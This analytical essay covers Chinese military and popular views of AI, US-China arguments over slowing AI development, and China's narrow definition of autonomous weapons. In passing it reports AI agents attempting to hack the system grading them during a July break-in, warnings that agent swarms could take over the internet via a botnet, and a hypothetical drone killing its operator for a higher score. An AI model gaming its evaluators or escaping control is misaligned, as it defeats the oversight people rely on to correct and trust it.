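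Of the 140 articles, 90 mentioned the United States. "USA" was among the 20 most frequent words and appeared more often than the names of all other countries combined. Interest in the subject was minimal until 2015. It grew after the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" strategy for keeping its military lead through new technology, and after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go in 2016.

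That year Hu Xiaofeng, who later co-wrote the *PLA Daily* article on AGI, argued that China could catch up gradually in mechanization and informatization. He feared that if it fell behind in intelligentization, it might never catch up, because war might come first. Some authors thought China also trailed Israel and Russia in putting AI to practical military use. Zeng concludes that the articles express admiration for American AI and focus more on narrowing the gap than on overtaking the United States.

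The word counts are good evidence that the topic received attention, but weak evidence of fear, because an engineer who describes an American drone in order to copy it adds as much to the count as a strategist who is afraid of it. Zeng bases the claims about admiration and anxiety on reading and quoting the articles, with no published coding scheme to show how many expressed each attitude. The study's warnings about a reckless arms race are mostly Zeng's own, and several rely on Western authors. The title search also missed articles that discuss topics such as "unmanned weapons" without using both search words, and the sample ends before Chinese companies such as DeepSeek had narrowed the gap in civilian AI.

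Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned in 2022 that reforms based on a vague understanding of AI could cause inefficiency and confusion and harm the PLA's modernization. Zeng found that such caution was rare.

The gap in military AI that worries the other authors may have been smaller than they believed. The earlier CSET study found that Chinese experts tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes by relying on outdated or inaccurate projections, and compared this to American fears of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. In 2025, Ding and Jiang similarly cited a system upgrade as one sign that AI is entering American nuclear command. The upgrade gave an old command system modern data storage and did not involve AI.

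### Fearing a race and joining it

Ding and Jiang warn that American military AI may set off an arms race. They then recommend that China improve its ability to fight intelligentized wars, with better chips, algorithms, command systems and unmanned weapons, and they hope that it will use the change in technology to overtake the leading power.

They see no contradiction, because in their account the United States started the race and China is only responding. They also argue that some military AI makes war less likely, because a better early-warning system gives leaders more time and more accurate information, which reduces the risk of a mistaken launch.

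This argument has some force, but an American could make the same argument about China. Sensors that warn of an attack can also help to find the other side's weapons. Yuan quotes a report that China has already put advanced sensors in the oceans and in space, with the eventual aim of tracking American submarines around the world. Such tracking would pose the same threat to America's second-strike capability that Ding and Jiang fear for China's.

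The table ranks the possible outcomes for China from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). The ranking shows why an author can sincerely fear a race and still want to join it.

| Outcome | If China wants only security | If China wants an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries hold back | 4 | 3 |
| Only China races | 3 | 4 |
| Both countries race | 2 | 2 |
| Only the United States races | 1 | 1 |

In either column, a Chinese strategist who expects the United States to race should recommend racing too, since 2 is better than 1. The columns differ only if he expects the United States to hold back. A China that wants an advantage would still race, but a China that wants only security would hold back too, and in that case the two countries could escape the race by learning to trust each other.

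Qi thinks the second column is closer to the truth for both countries. Each wants to use the new technology to change the situation in its own favour, he writes, and they could "win the race but lose security". If he is right, reassurances will not be enough, and each country will need some way to check what the other is building. Ding and Jiang explain that this is difficult because, while inspectors can count missile silos, military AI is software that can sit in an ordinary data centre, and its owner can change it after the inspectors leave.

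## Military enthusiasts and popular talk about autonomous combat

Chinese strategists worry about escalation in journals that few people outside the profession read, but many more have probably seen state television's footage of a robot "wolf" with a rifle on its back. There seems to be no systematic study of how military enthusiasts talk about AI, and outsiders know very little about what they think of such machines. The few popular reactions on record show amusement and pride, with almost no fear.

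### Who the enthusiasts are and what they watch

The March 2024 Radio Free Asia article *China's 'military fans' could run afoul of national security laws* describes people who report on new weapons, compare the PLA's regional commands, and photograph military aircraft to record their markings. They use the same platforms as nationalist commentators who boast about a future invasion of Taiwan. The two groups overlap, but a plane-spotter may be much more interested in aircraft than in Taiwan.

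Enthusiasts gather on the microblog Weibo, the video site Bilibili, the short-video app Douyin and the question-and-answer site Zhihu, and in the comments on Guancha, a nationalist news site. There is no good estimate of how many there are or how many use each platform.

Much of what military enthusiasts watch comes from the army. During the drills around Taiwan in August 2022, state media, official accounts, military bloggers and ordinary users shared videos of missile launches, some with cinematic music added, according to What's on Weibo's *China ‘Strikes Back’* (2022). Many users had been angry that Nancy Pelosi "had gotten away too easy" with her visit, and their mood improved once the firing began. A blogger with more than 3 million followers posted a clip of the action star Wu Jing raising both middle fingers.

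The party has also changed its style to suit its audience, moving from slogans and dry study materials to internet humour and rap, according to The Star's *China’s state media turns to social media and AI to tell its story* (2026). Fan and Chang (2024), two Taiwanese military officers, describe how the PLA uses *PLA Daily*, WeChat and Douyin together to spread its political messages.

Some YouTube channels reuse official footage with AI voice-overs and English subtitles, apparently for foreigners. A popular clip may therefore be the army's own work, in which case its popularity partly reflects the army's skill at publicity. Former civil servants, defence officials and researchers also use their inside knowledge to attract followers, which led the Ministry of State Security to warn them about leaking secrets.

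### What the 2025 rules let people post

In February 2025 ten departments, led by the Cyberspace Administration and the Central Military Commission's Political Work Department, issued rules on military information online. The 30 articles took effect on 1 March (Jiang, 2025, *China unveils rules on dissemination of military information*). People who run military accounts must verify their identities and display a special marker, and they need permission to use names such as "People's Liberation Army", according to David Bandurski of the China Media Project.

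*Military Content Restrictions Could Indicate Trouble Ahead* (Hope, 2025) describes the rules on military content. The rules list eleven kinds of acceptable post, beginning with those that publicize Xi's political and military thought. They ban military secrets, unpublished information and attacks on the party's absolute leadership of the army. Platforms must employ editors with "political literacy" as well as military knowledge. Hope attributes the rules to fear of leaks, fake official websites and stories that damage the PLA's reputation.

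Enthusiasts had reason to be careful even before this, because the Ministry of State Security had warned in December 2023 that people who published details of new equipment could go to prison, for three to seven years in the most serious cases. On 14 August, about three weeks before a major parade, the regulator publicized cases of accounts that had broken the 2025 rules, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China published typical cases following investigation* (2025). A second round followed in October.

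None of the provisions Hope describes mentions AI, so enthusiasts may still worry about it in public. But the rules make some worries much safer to express than others. An enthusiast who writes that American drones might massacre civilians is repeating what officials say, while one who writes that a Chinese robot fired at its handlers in a drill reveals unpublished information and embarrasses the army. The posts that stay online will therefore probably make Chinese people seem more afraid of American machines, and less afraid of Chinese ones, than they are.

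### Danger as an American problem

State media encourage the same division. For *Showcasing power, performing responsibility* (2025), Bächle and Liu collected around 50 articles about military AI that state outlets published between 2017 and 2024. They found the articles by searching for the Chinese terms for "military AI", "autonomous weapon" and "unmanned system", then read them for common themes.

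They found steady caution about military AI and no endorsement of autonomous weapons. In 2018 *PLA Daily* called AI a double-edged sword and warned that unmanned systems under electronic or cyber attack might turn against their operators. Less than a month later, after Xi had urged scientists to explore AI boldly, the newspaper said that too much worry could hold the technology back. Such optimism was very rare by 2023 and 2024. Several outlets covering a 2024 conference in Vienna repeated the Austrian foreign minister's warning of an "Oppenheimer moment", a reference to the physicist who led the development of the atomic bomb.

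In September 2023, *PLA Daily* published one of the most vivid stories, in which an AI drone in a simulation supposedly killed its own operator because he was keeping it from a higher score. The story came from an American colonel's talk at a conference in London. By early June, he had already explained that it was a thought experiment and that no such simulation had taken place. It still illustrates well how a badly chosen goal can make a machine dangerous.

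At least a third of the articles from 2023 and 2024 on *People's Daily*'s website focused on the American military, usually critically. Bächle and Liu contrast this with an encouraging report on South Africa's new defence AI centre that mentioned no risks, though they rightly treat it as an anecdote. The most explicit references to China's own military AI concerned flight training. They conclude that China uses this caution to present itself as a responsible power, but allow that secrecy may also explain why state media write so little about Chinese systems.

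Bächle and Liu's evidence for the American focus is fairly good, but their claim that the subject gets little attention is weaker. Their searches for "military AI" and "autonomous weapons" on *People's Daily*'s website returned fewer than 20 articles a year. Lim used broader search terms and found almost a thousand articles in *PLA Daily* in 2018 alone. Bächle and Liu took their terms from documents of bodies such as the UN, but Chinese military writers often use other words.

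The same problem affects Bächle and Liu's brief look at Zhihu, which has more than 220 million users. A question there about how armies use AI had 18 answers, and one about what attitude to take towards lethal autonomous weapons had only one. They suggest that this may reflect a lack of public interest. But "lethal autonomous weapons" is a diplomats' term, and enthusiasts would probably use more specific names, such as "robot wolves".

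### Robot wolves and a washing machine

The robot wolves show how an official image of unmanned combat spreads. A state arms company presented them at Airshow China in 2024. To Vima's *China Victory Day Parade* reports that they weigh about 70 kilograms each and that, according to the state broadcaster CCTV, they are meant to reduce casualties by replacing soldiers in deadly situations. CCTV also showed them in combat drills with rifles that can hit targets up to 100 metres away (Wilkins, *China Shows Off Armed Attack Robots*). They appeared in the Beijing parade on 3 September 2025, and in March 2026 state media showed packs of them in an urban combat drill, according to eWeek's *China Unveils Rifle-Armed Robot Dog ‘Wolf Packs’ for AI Warfare* (2026).

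CCTV emphasised that the wolves would save Chinese soldiers' lives. Semafor's *China military parade shows off AI weaponry* (2025) described the same machines as able to hunt down enemy soldiers. Chinese viewers who hear mainly the first description have little reason to fear the wolves as they might fear a robot that could take their job, because a machine that replaces a soldier may save his life. There is no evidence on whether soldiers and their parents see it that way.

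Coverage of the parade also praised autonomy more openly than Bächle and Liu's findings would suggest. They observe that state media usually use the word 自主 about weapons to mean that China developed them independently. The Guiyang Evening News (2025) used it in that sense for three torpedoes in the parade. In the next sentence, it praised a new sea mine as a "divine weapon" that could identify and attack targets by itself (自主识别、自主攻击). Naval mines, however, have gone off at passing ships without human orders for more than a century.

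Parade coverage may also be using the term "AI" more freely. Coverage of the 2019 parade described equipment as "unmanned" and did not mention AI, whereas ECNS's *China's V-Day parade showcases unmanned, AI-powered military gear* (2025) puts AI in its headline. ECNS writes in English, so the headline may reflect what the state wants foreigners to notice. But the next day Ge Lide (2025) also told Chinese readers, in *China Youth Daily*, that war was moving quickly towards its intelligentized form.

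The popular reaction is much harder to find. Koetse, in *China's "Post Parade Afterglow"*, reports hundreds of hashtags about the parade, but the examples in the headline are Vladimir Putin's happiness in China and participants' sunburn "medals". The clearest reaction to a weapon was a joking nickname for the LY-1, a laser for warships with a large white casing and a dark blue screen. Internet users called it the "washing machine" (洗衣机), according to a post on the portal NetEase. The nickname refers to the laser's shape rather than its intended uses, which include shooting down unmanned craft.

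In a ten-second home-made video, a drone and a robot dog fire fireworks at each other, and the dog dodges as the drone circles. Tens of thousands of people liked the video, and many compared it to real warfare, according to Zhang Tong in *Drone meets robotic dog*. One commenter predicted that history would remember the fight as the first war between machines.

The commenters sounded excited, but it is unclear about what. Nobody knew whether the drone and the dog were autonomous or whether two people were steering them, and the Chinese word 无人 ("unmanned") covers both. Popular enthusiasm for unmanned war is therefore poor evidence of enthusiasm for machines that decide to kill, and the polls on military AI are a better guide.

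### The wars in Ukraine and Iran

A novelist writing in Science and Technology Daily (2026) describes a reaction to drone warfare that is more confusion about which weapons still work than fear of losing control of them. He recalls the shock in July of that year, after the American military used unmanned boats in an attack for the first time, against an Iranian naval base. He writes that drones had turned the tank, once the king of land warfare, into a turtle hiding in its shell, and that cheap unmanned boats had beaten Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Many people, he says, said they could no longer understand war (看不懂).

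Chinese social media users often judge foreign wars by what they mean for China. After Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky argued in the White House in February 2025, a nationalist Weibo blogger with more than 335,000 followers declared full support for Zelensky. What's on Weibo reported that March that the blogger did not mind whom Zelensky betrayed, as long as it wasn't China. The posts quoted in the report are about diplomacy and Taiwan, not drones, and are mostly by political commentators.

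During the Iran war, a popular Douyin influencer mocked the United States for backing down, according to DW. The Chinese military's account posted a video that used satellite images to analyse American deployments in the Gulf, and it received more than 6 million likes. DW suggests that Chinese viewers may be eager to study American tactics. That is possible, but the likes don't show whether viewers admired the analysis, hated the Americans or just enjoyed the pictures.

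These reactions bear indirectly on escalation. The relief on Weibo when China fired missiles in August 2022 suggests that a loud part of the public rewards the government for using force. After a drone incident near Taiwan, the same users might demand a response before either side knew what had happened, or they might shrug off the loss of a machine. The evidence doesn't show which is more likely.

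### Terminators as warnings and as equipment

Popular fiction gives people a shared picture of AI turning on humans. Jiang Bin, the defence ministry's spokesman, used it in March 2026 when he criticised American military AI. He warned of loss of control and said that the disaster in *The Terminator* could even come true. He called the film American and again presented the danger as coming from abroad.

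The official English version of his statement also goes further than the Chinese. In both, humans must take the lead in military uses of AI, but only the English adds that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control. Enthusiasts who read the statement in Chinese would therefore have come across the frightening film but not this promise, which is the firmest in the statement.

The novelist in Science and Technology Daily, by contrast, lists *The Terminator* with *Transformers* and *Ghost in the Shell* as works that show off new kinds of unmanned equipment. He does notice the danger in the American film *Stealth*, where lightning strikes an aircraft's flight computer and makes it self-aware. He calls this crossing an important boundary. His own novel, 玄机无界, is about a struggle over "control of the brain" (制脑权) that involves armies, technology and business.

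In the 2023 Chinese blockbuster *The Wandering Earth II*, the computer 550W, which later calls itself MOSS, turns out to have helped cause the disasters that threaten humanity. Its makers built it to help save the Earth, so the film is much closer to the problem of loss of control than a story about an evil robot would be. The film's popularity doesn't show that viewers expect something similar to happen, and nobody seems to have studied whether those who saw it trust military AI less.

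### What a proper study would need

There is little fear in this material. Enthusiasts may not feel much of it or may not post about it, censors may remove such posts, or reporters may prefer livelier comments. The known reactions include no dated posts about civilian casualties or about Chinese machines turning on their operators, but they are only a handful of jokes and boasts, too few to show that such posts are rare.

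Even a complete archive of comments would mislead if it counted comments rather than people. Suppose that 10,000 people follow a military account. A hundred of them write ten comments each, and 90% of those are boastful. Another 900 write one comment each, and 40% of those are boastful. The share of boastful comments is

(900 + 360) ÷ 1,900 ≈ 66%

But if each person is consistent, only 450 of the 1,000 commenters are boastful, or 45%, and the other 9,000 followers have said nothing.

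Research on related subjects shows that a better study is feasible. *Fans, not celebrities, drive nationalism on Chinese social media* (University of Michigan, 2025) reports on an analysis of more than 8 million Weibo posts and comments, which found that nationalist messages from fans predicted more patriotic posts by celebrities, while celebrities had little measurable influence on fans. The same method could test whether enthusiasts follow the army's footage or the army makes footage that enthusiasts already like. *Patriotic rabbits or toxic men* (2025) examines how people judge the online language of fans of a patriotic cartoon on Bilibili and Weibo. *China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026) maps the Chinese debate on that subject, but from official, military and academic sources.

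A study of enthusiasts would have to choose accounts by a fixed rule, include small ones, and separate state accounts from private ones. Lim's keyword method for War on the Rocks would be a useful start if the researchers added slang and nicknames. People who read Chinese would then have to classify a random sample by hand, because a program could easily mistake a sarcastic boast for a real one. They should record whose machine each writer fears, and whether the writer imagines a remote-controlled weapon or an autonomous one.

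The researchers would also have to save posts within minutes of publication and check later which had disappeared. If posts about Chinese robots attacking their operators disappeared much more often than similar posts about American robots, that would be good evidence that the posts still online understate fear of China's own machines. People also delete their own posts, and many never write what they expect a censor to remove, so the researchers would need confidential interviews as well.

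## How Chinese and Western accounts of AI danger differ

Chinese state media tend to present military AI as an American danger, and many Americans present powerful AI as a Chinese one. Both tendencies appeared in September 2026, when the head of an American AI company asked the industry to slow down. A Chinese state newspaper accused him of following a Cold War script, and the American president said the danger was exaggerated. Surveys of the general public partly support the common contrast between a hopeful China and a frightened West, but the arguments in September did not divide by country.

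### The exchange of September 2026

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to help build its successors, and this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was the July break-in at Hugging Face, during which OpenAI's agents also tried to hack the system that graded them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

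He used "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outsiders would confirm they had. He proposed three steps: leading companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

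China objected to what Anthropic's CEO wrote about it. According to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026), he warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). He believed these measures could significantly widen America's lead over the next three to five years.

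The *Global Times*, a state-run tabloid, replied within a day. Its Chinese commentary called the proposal a "Cold War script" (冷战剧本) and said the plan was to strangle China at technological chokepoints (卡脖子) first, then offer conditional talks on slowing down together. This summary is hostile but not unfair, since Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time without giving up America's lead.

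The same commentary agrees that rapid progress in AI has brought a danger of losing control, and calls this a problem for all humanity. Foreign readers could easily miss this concession. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the accusations at length but omits it.

Translation had a similar effect on the foreign ministry's reply. In Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), the spokesman Guo Jiakun appears to dismiss fear of AI. But in the state broadcaster CCTV's Chinese report, he condemned people who spread "threat narratives" (威胁叙事), in answer to a question about American companies that call China's AI a threat to the United States. He was rejecting a claim about China and gave no opinion on whether AI might escape control.

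*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports, probably mistakenly, that China's commerce ministry denounced Amodei's essay. The article it relies on, Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), reports that the ministry spoke days before the essay came out, in response to American accusations of distillation.

Donald Trump was much more dismissive of the danger than Chinese officials. On 13 September he said "very negative forces" were bringing up things about AI that would not happen, according to Reuters' *Trump says ‘very negative forces’ raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026). He wanted the United States to stay ahead because "whoever wins AI wins".

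### What the worst outcome would be

American accounts of the danger differed. Two Anthropic researchers had recently warned that AI could lead to human extinction in the not-too-distant future. For Trump, the worst outcome was evidently that China would win the AI race. Amodei feared both outcomes, and Bauschard (2026) considers this a contradiction in *The Race to What?*. If AI may soon escape human control, an American lead does not guarantee that Americans will control what they have built.

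Bauschard also thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A slightly better model does not by itself win a war, which also depends on factories, energy, engineers, minerals and allies. If AI became powerful enough to make those irrelevant, it would also be much harder to control. This is a good objection to the idea that any lead is decisive, but it is less effective against a narrower worry, such as a state using a better model to break into another's power grid, which would not require dominance.

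Chinese writers disagree with one another too. The November article in *Qiushi* warned of a threat to human survival, while the strategists who study escalation mostly fear that AI will help start a nuclear war. The *Global Times* commentary presents American "hegemony" over AI as the worst outcome, with China shut out of both the market and the rule-making.

Most definitions of the English term "existential risk" include not only extinction but also the collapse of civilization or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The usual Chinese translation is 生存风险, literally "survival risk". In *Existential Risk*, a commentary for the SOAS China Institute in London, Gittings (2025) found that Chinese authors mostly use this term when they translate or summarize foreign research. One example is a long 2022 review of Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*.

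An official English translation may use the word "existential" where the Chinese original does not. In the preface to its 2023 proposal for a "global community of shared future", China's State Council wrote, in the English version, that the survival of human civilization has become an "existential issue". The Chinese adjective is 现实, which means "actual" or "realistic". The translator made the phrase sound like Western risk research, but Gittings rightly finds the sentence striking anyway, because it raises the question of whether civilization can survive.

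Gittings reports that later commentaries on the document passed over its opening warning and returned to familiar themes such as opposing hegemony. He also went through the 2024 issues of six leading Chinese foreign affairs journals and found only a few articles that discussed the global crisis. One essay listed climate change, terrorism, crime, pandemics and refugees as threats that need a global response.

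These findings are weaker evidence about AI than they may seem. An earlier research note, *China's Perception of Existential Risk* (Gittings 2024), deliberately excluded AI from the project, except for the chance that its misuse might set off a nuclear war. By 2025 Gittings counted AI and climate change as two existential risks that China was increasingly addressing, but he relied on someone else's account of Chinese research and policy on AI. Officials who write about AI escaping its makers use the term 失控 (loss of control), so a search for 生存风险 (existential risk) would miss some of the most alarming official texts. The rarity of 生存风险 therefore shows mainly that Chinese officials did not adopt a foreign category that groups AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

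When Gittings searched online in English for "China" and "existential risk", the results that came up most readily were about China as an "existential threat" to Western countries. Much of the September argument shifted between these two ideas, a *risk* that everybody faces and a *threat* from an enemy.

### Whose AI is dangerous

In March 2026, Jiang Bin of the Chinese defence ministry warned of a *Terminator* disaster while criticising American military AI. According to The Truth International's *Beijing raises ethical concerns over battlefield algorithms*, he was responding to reports that the Pentagon wanted American technology companies to give the military unrestricted access to their AI. He said China opposed using AI to seek absolute military dominance or to violate other countries' sovereignty. He also said that letting algorithms decide who lives could weaken accountability in war.

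Jiang's argument combines two dangers that need not occur together: an army using obedient weapons without ethical limits, and machines that stop obeying, as in the film. Jiang would have to explain why an army without ethical limits is also likely to lose control of its systems. Such an army might skip safety tests in its hurry, but he did not make that argument, and it would apply equally to the PLA, which Xi told in July to adopt more AI.

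Amodei also connects these two dangers, proposing export controls and slower development as parts of one plan, although an authoritarian government with obedient AI is a different problem from a swarm of agents that ignores its instructions. But he applies the second danger to his own company too. He wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, and that every leading developer should act as though the July break-in had happened to it. Chinese officials have described dangerous behaviour in models generally, but when they name a culprit it is usually American. This is partly because American companies publish their accidents, so critics in Beijing can quote them.

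An American newspaper commentary said that the United States regards advanced AI as a nuclear weapon, which its owner must guard closely, while China sees it as closer to nuclear energy, which countries can share and sell. *‘Nuclear energy’ or ‘nuclear weapons’?* (2026), a 22 July editorial in the state-run Global Times, accepts the comparison as imprecise but useful. Its main objection to the weapons view is that it treats one country's progress as another's loss, and so leads to chip controls and suspicion of open-source models.

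Comparing AI to nuclear energy is less flattering to China than the editors seem to think. Nuclear power stations have melted down without being attacked, because of bad designs and operators' mistakes, and the July break-in looks more like that kind of accident than a bombing. Someone who thought of AI as nuclear energy would therefore worry a good deal about accidents, demand licences and inspections, and hesitate to give the technology away.

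### Whether slowing down would help

Amodei's case for slowing down depends on how developers would use the time. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to deceive anybody or act coherently, and studying them for dangerous behaviour would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. The models of 2026 do misbehave, so researchers can learn from them. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) records that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI came to a similar view. Pachocki thought no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to continue at full speed for much longer, and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common.

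A made-up calculation shows why Amodei ties the slowdown to chip controls. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead and drop to half speed, while Chinese companies continue at full speed. The lead then disappears in

8 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 16 months

In that time the Americans make eight months' worth of progress, so they have gained eight months for safety work. If chip controls hold the Chinese companies to three-quarters speed, the lead lasts

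8 ÷ (0.75 − 0.5) = 32 months

and the Americans gain 16 months. On these numbers, only the second case gives Amodei his extra year or two. But the additional time comes entirely from holding China back, which is exactly what the *Global Times* objects to. If both countries slowed down equally, the Americans could take as long as they liked without losing their lead, and so could the Chinese without falling further behind.

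Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, found Amodei's plan contradictory because Amodei accepts that pacing AI development globally needs China's cooperation, yet asks Washington to hold China back. The two positions are logically compatible, since countries often press a rival and negotiate with it at the same time. But there is a serious practical difficulty, because a government that expects its rival to use the slowdown to get further ahead has little reason to join.

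The *Global Times* adds that cutting China out would make a loss of control more likely, but does not explain how. Separate industries might share less about their accidents, but fewer chips would also mean fewer very powerful models, which should reduce the risk.

Many Americans thought the plan was too soft on China. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) sided with Trump, and Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said that the country would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium. Chinese experts quoted in the *Global Times* article *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi Xijia, 2026) dismissed the American debate because they thought both camps wanted to contain China and preserve American dominance. Both camps do want America to stay ahead, but it is odd to call the conflict unreal when whether the leading companies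 slow down makes a large difference to the chance of an accident, including in China.

In November, Amodei (2026) clarified in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he was not proposing to stop or pause AI, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build it first. He now wanted laws with speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement. This brought him nearer to Zhong, who called for faster governance and continued development in a July article on *Qiushi*'s website. They still disagree about whether development itself should slow down.

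### Whether China is trying to build AGI

Whether China is racing at all matters to this argument. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk at Cambridge, and Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese industrial policy, doubt that Beijing is racing for AGI. The China analyst Matthew Johnson thinks that China is pursuing it. Three claims are easy to confuse here: that some Chinese companies want to build AGI, that the state wants them to, and that the state is trying to build it before the United States does.

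The case that China is not racing to build AGI starts with party documents. The plan for 2026–30 has only an ambiguous half-sentence on 通用人工智能, and the official account of the Politburo's 2025 study session did not mention AGI. Chinese companies also give away models that a government would have reason to keep secret if it expected AGI to be decisive. The *Global Times* claims more than 10 billion downloads. This is decent evidence that Beijing does not yet see AI as a contest that only one country can win, but it is not conclusive, because a company that is behind may publish its models to win customers from the leader.

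Some of the same texts can also support the opposing case. If the half-sentence does mean AGI, then exploring a path to it is national policy, even if the policy is stated briefly. Zhipu's plan for a model that trains itself can also support this case, since it is hard to describe as an ordinary business application.

The official warnings of 2026 are only indirect evidence in this dispute. The passages on self-improving AI in TC260's third framework and in *Qiushi* make it hard to argue that the Chinese state has not noticed where the technology may be going. But both texts are warnings, and a government can warn about something it has no plan to build. The first of the three claims is therefore well supported, and the second is uncertain. There is little public evidence for the third, although a secret programme would leave little public evidence even if it existed.

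What Amodei fears could happen even if China is not racing for AGI. A country that wanted only better software could still end up with a system as dangerous as one its government had set out to build. In an interview quoted by the *Global Times*, Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said that China could catch up with American developers as soon as this year. If the doubters are right that China is not racing for AGI, the case for hurrying is weaker, and the United States would lose less by slowing down than Leavy and Mike Johnson suppose.

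### Who should be in charge

Amodei wants outside evaluators, such as the American organization METR, to work inside AI companies, as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Under his proposal, democratic governments would support common limits, partly because the law makes it hard for competitors to agree on them alone. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him about the race to the bottom but asks whether the AI industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Mike Johnson said companies could regulate themselves. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted them held accountable for what they build, so long as America stayed ahead.

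Chinese officials give governments the main role. Jiang wanted global rules made through the United Nations, and Guo asked all parties to promote "open and inclusive" development. These calls for openness address who takes part, but not what they could forbid or how anyone would check compliance. Amodei's plan includes a way to check, at least within America. It is much weaker abroad, because Beijing would be very unlikely to let METR's staff work inside a Chinese laboratory, and Washington would be just as unwilling to admit Chinese inspectors to Anthropic.

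Some Americans wanted something more modest. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked both governments to use their September talks to define urgent safety concerns and share research. By contrast, the Chinese experts in the *Global Times* reports barely disagreed with one another, which reflects how the newspaper chooses experts more than what Chinese specialists think.

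### Optimists and pessimists in both countries

The table compares a few of the people and texts in this argument. They are enough to test the claim that Westerners fear AI and Chinese people do not, though they are not a representative sample.

| Speaker or text | Is loss of control a serious danger? | Should AI development slow down? |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | Yes | Yes, while America keeps its lead |
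| Pachocki, OpenAI | Yes | Yes, with voluntary slowdowns |
| Trump | No, the concerns are exaggerated | No |
| *Global Times* commentary | Yes, for all humanity | Not on Amodei's terms |
| Zhong, on *Qiushi*'s website | Yes | No, govern it faster |
| Xu, Huawei | Unsure that Chinese AI is advanced enough | No, it may need to speed up |

The answers about danger do not divide consistently by nationality. The most confident person in the table is the American president, who dismissed the concerns two months after Xi had called for measures against loss of control. The national difference is clearer among company leaders, since Amodei and Pachocki sound much more worried than Xu. It is clearest in the last column, where only Americans want to slow down. Even that difference partly reflects who is ahead, because leading companies can slow down and keep their lead for a while, but a slowdown would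 prevent the others from catching up.

Commentators in both countries are also suspicious of Anthropic. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, told the *Global Times* that making AI sound mysterious and dangerous raises technology companies' importance and valuations. The American investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to concentrate power in his own company. The Cold War comparison had also already appeared in the West, when The Decoder applied it to another of Amodei's essays in June. Amodei does have a commercial interest in restricting his competitors, but his warning may still be true, and the July break-in happened at a rival company.

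Neither government intends to stop building AI, and each gives the other as a reason. Gittings argued in 2024 that China and the West cooperate less on shared dangers when they see each other as existential threats, and that this is a greater threat than those either side attributes to the other. The September exchange is an example, since Beijing answered the part about China and largely ignored the part about agents. Despite this hostility, the White House announced later that month, during Xi's visit to the United States, a hotline on which the two governments could report AI incidents to each other.

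## What rules on autonomous weapons China accepts and refuses

Chinese officials who call for UN rules on military AI rarely explain what those rules should forbid. They have been most specific about autonomous weapons, in papers for the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. China has said since 2018 that it wants to ban fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that the ban would cover almost no weapons that armies are known to want.

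### The five characteristics

China submitted its definition to the CCW's expert group in April 2018. Kania (2020), in *“AI weapons” in Chinese military innovation*, lists its five characteristics:

- **Lethality.** The weapon can kill.
- **Autonomy.** No human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
- **No means of termination.** Once it has started, nobody can stop it.
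- **Indiscriminate effect.** It attacks regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- **Evolution.** It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

The definition most naturally means that a weapon must have all five features to be banned, so each feature narrows the ban. Kania points out that no army seems to want a weapon that its operators can never stop. The laws of war already forbid weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. A weapon that kept learning in battle would be a risk to its owner, because an enemy could feed it misleading data. China also proposed to ban only the use of such weapons, which would leave states free to develop them.

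Three examples show how little the definition covers. The first is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles over an area, looks for enemy radars and dives into one. Its operator can call it back until it dives. The second is a swarm of 100 drones that an officer sends into an area where the enemy is jamming all radio signals. The drones recognise tanks, divide the targets among themselves and attack, and nobody can contact them until they leave the area. The third is an old landmine that explodes under anything heavy enough.

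| Characteristic | Loitering munition with recall | Swarm out of radio contact | Old landmine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human control during the task | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody can stop it | No | Yes, while the jamming lasts | Yes, until someone clears it |
| Indiscriminate | No, it attacks only radars | No, it attacks only tanks | Yes |
| Learns and evolves | No | No | No |
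| Covered by the ban | No | No | No |

The swarm chooses every target itself and nobody can call it off, which is probably what most people imagine when they hear "killer robot". The ban does not cover it, because its software can recognise a tank and does not change in flight. The landmine contains no computer, but it comes closest to meeting the definition.

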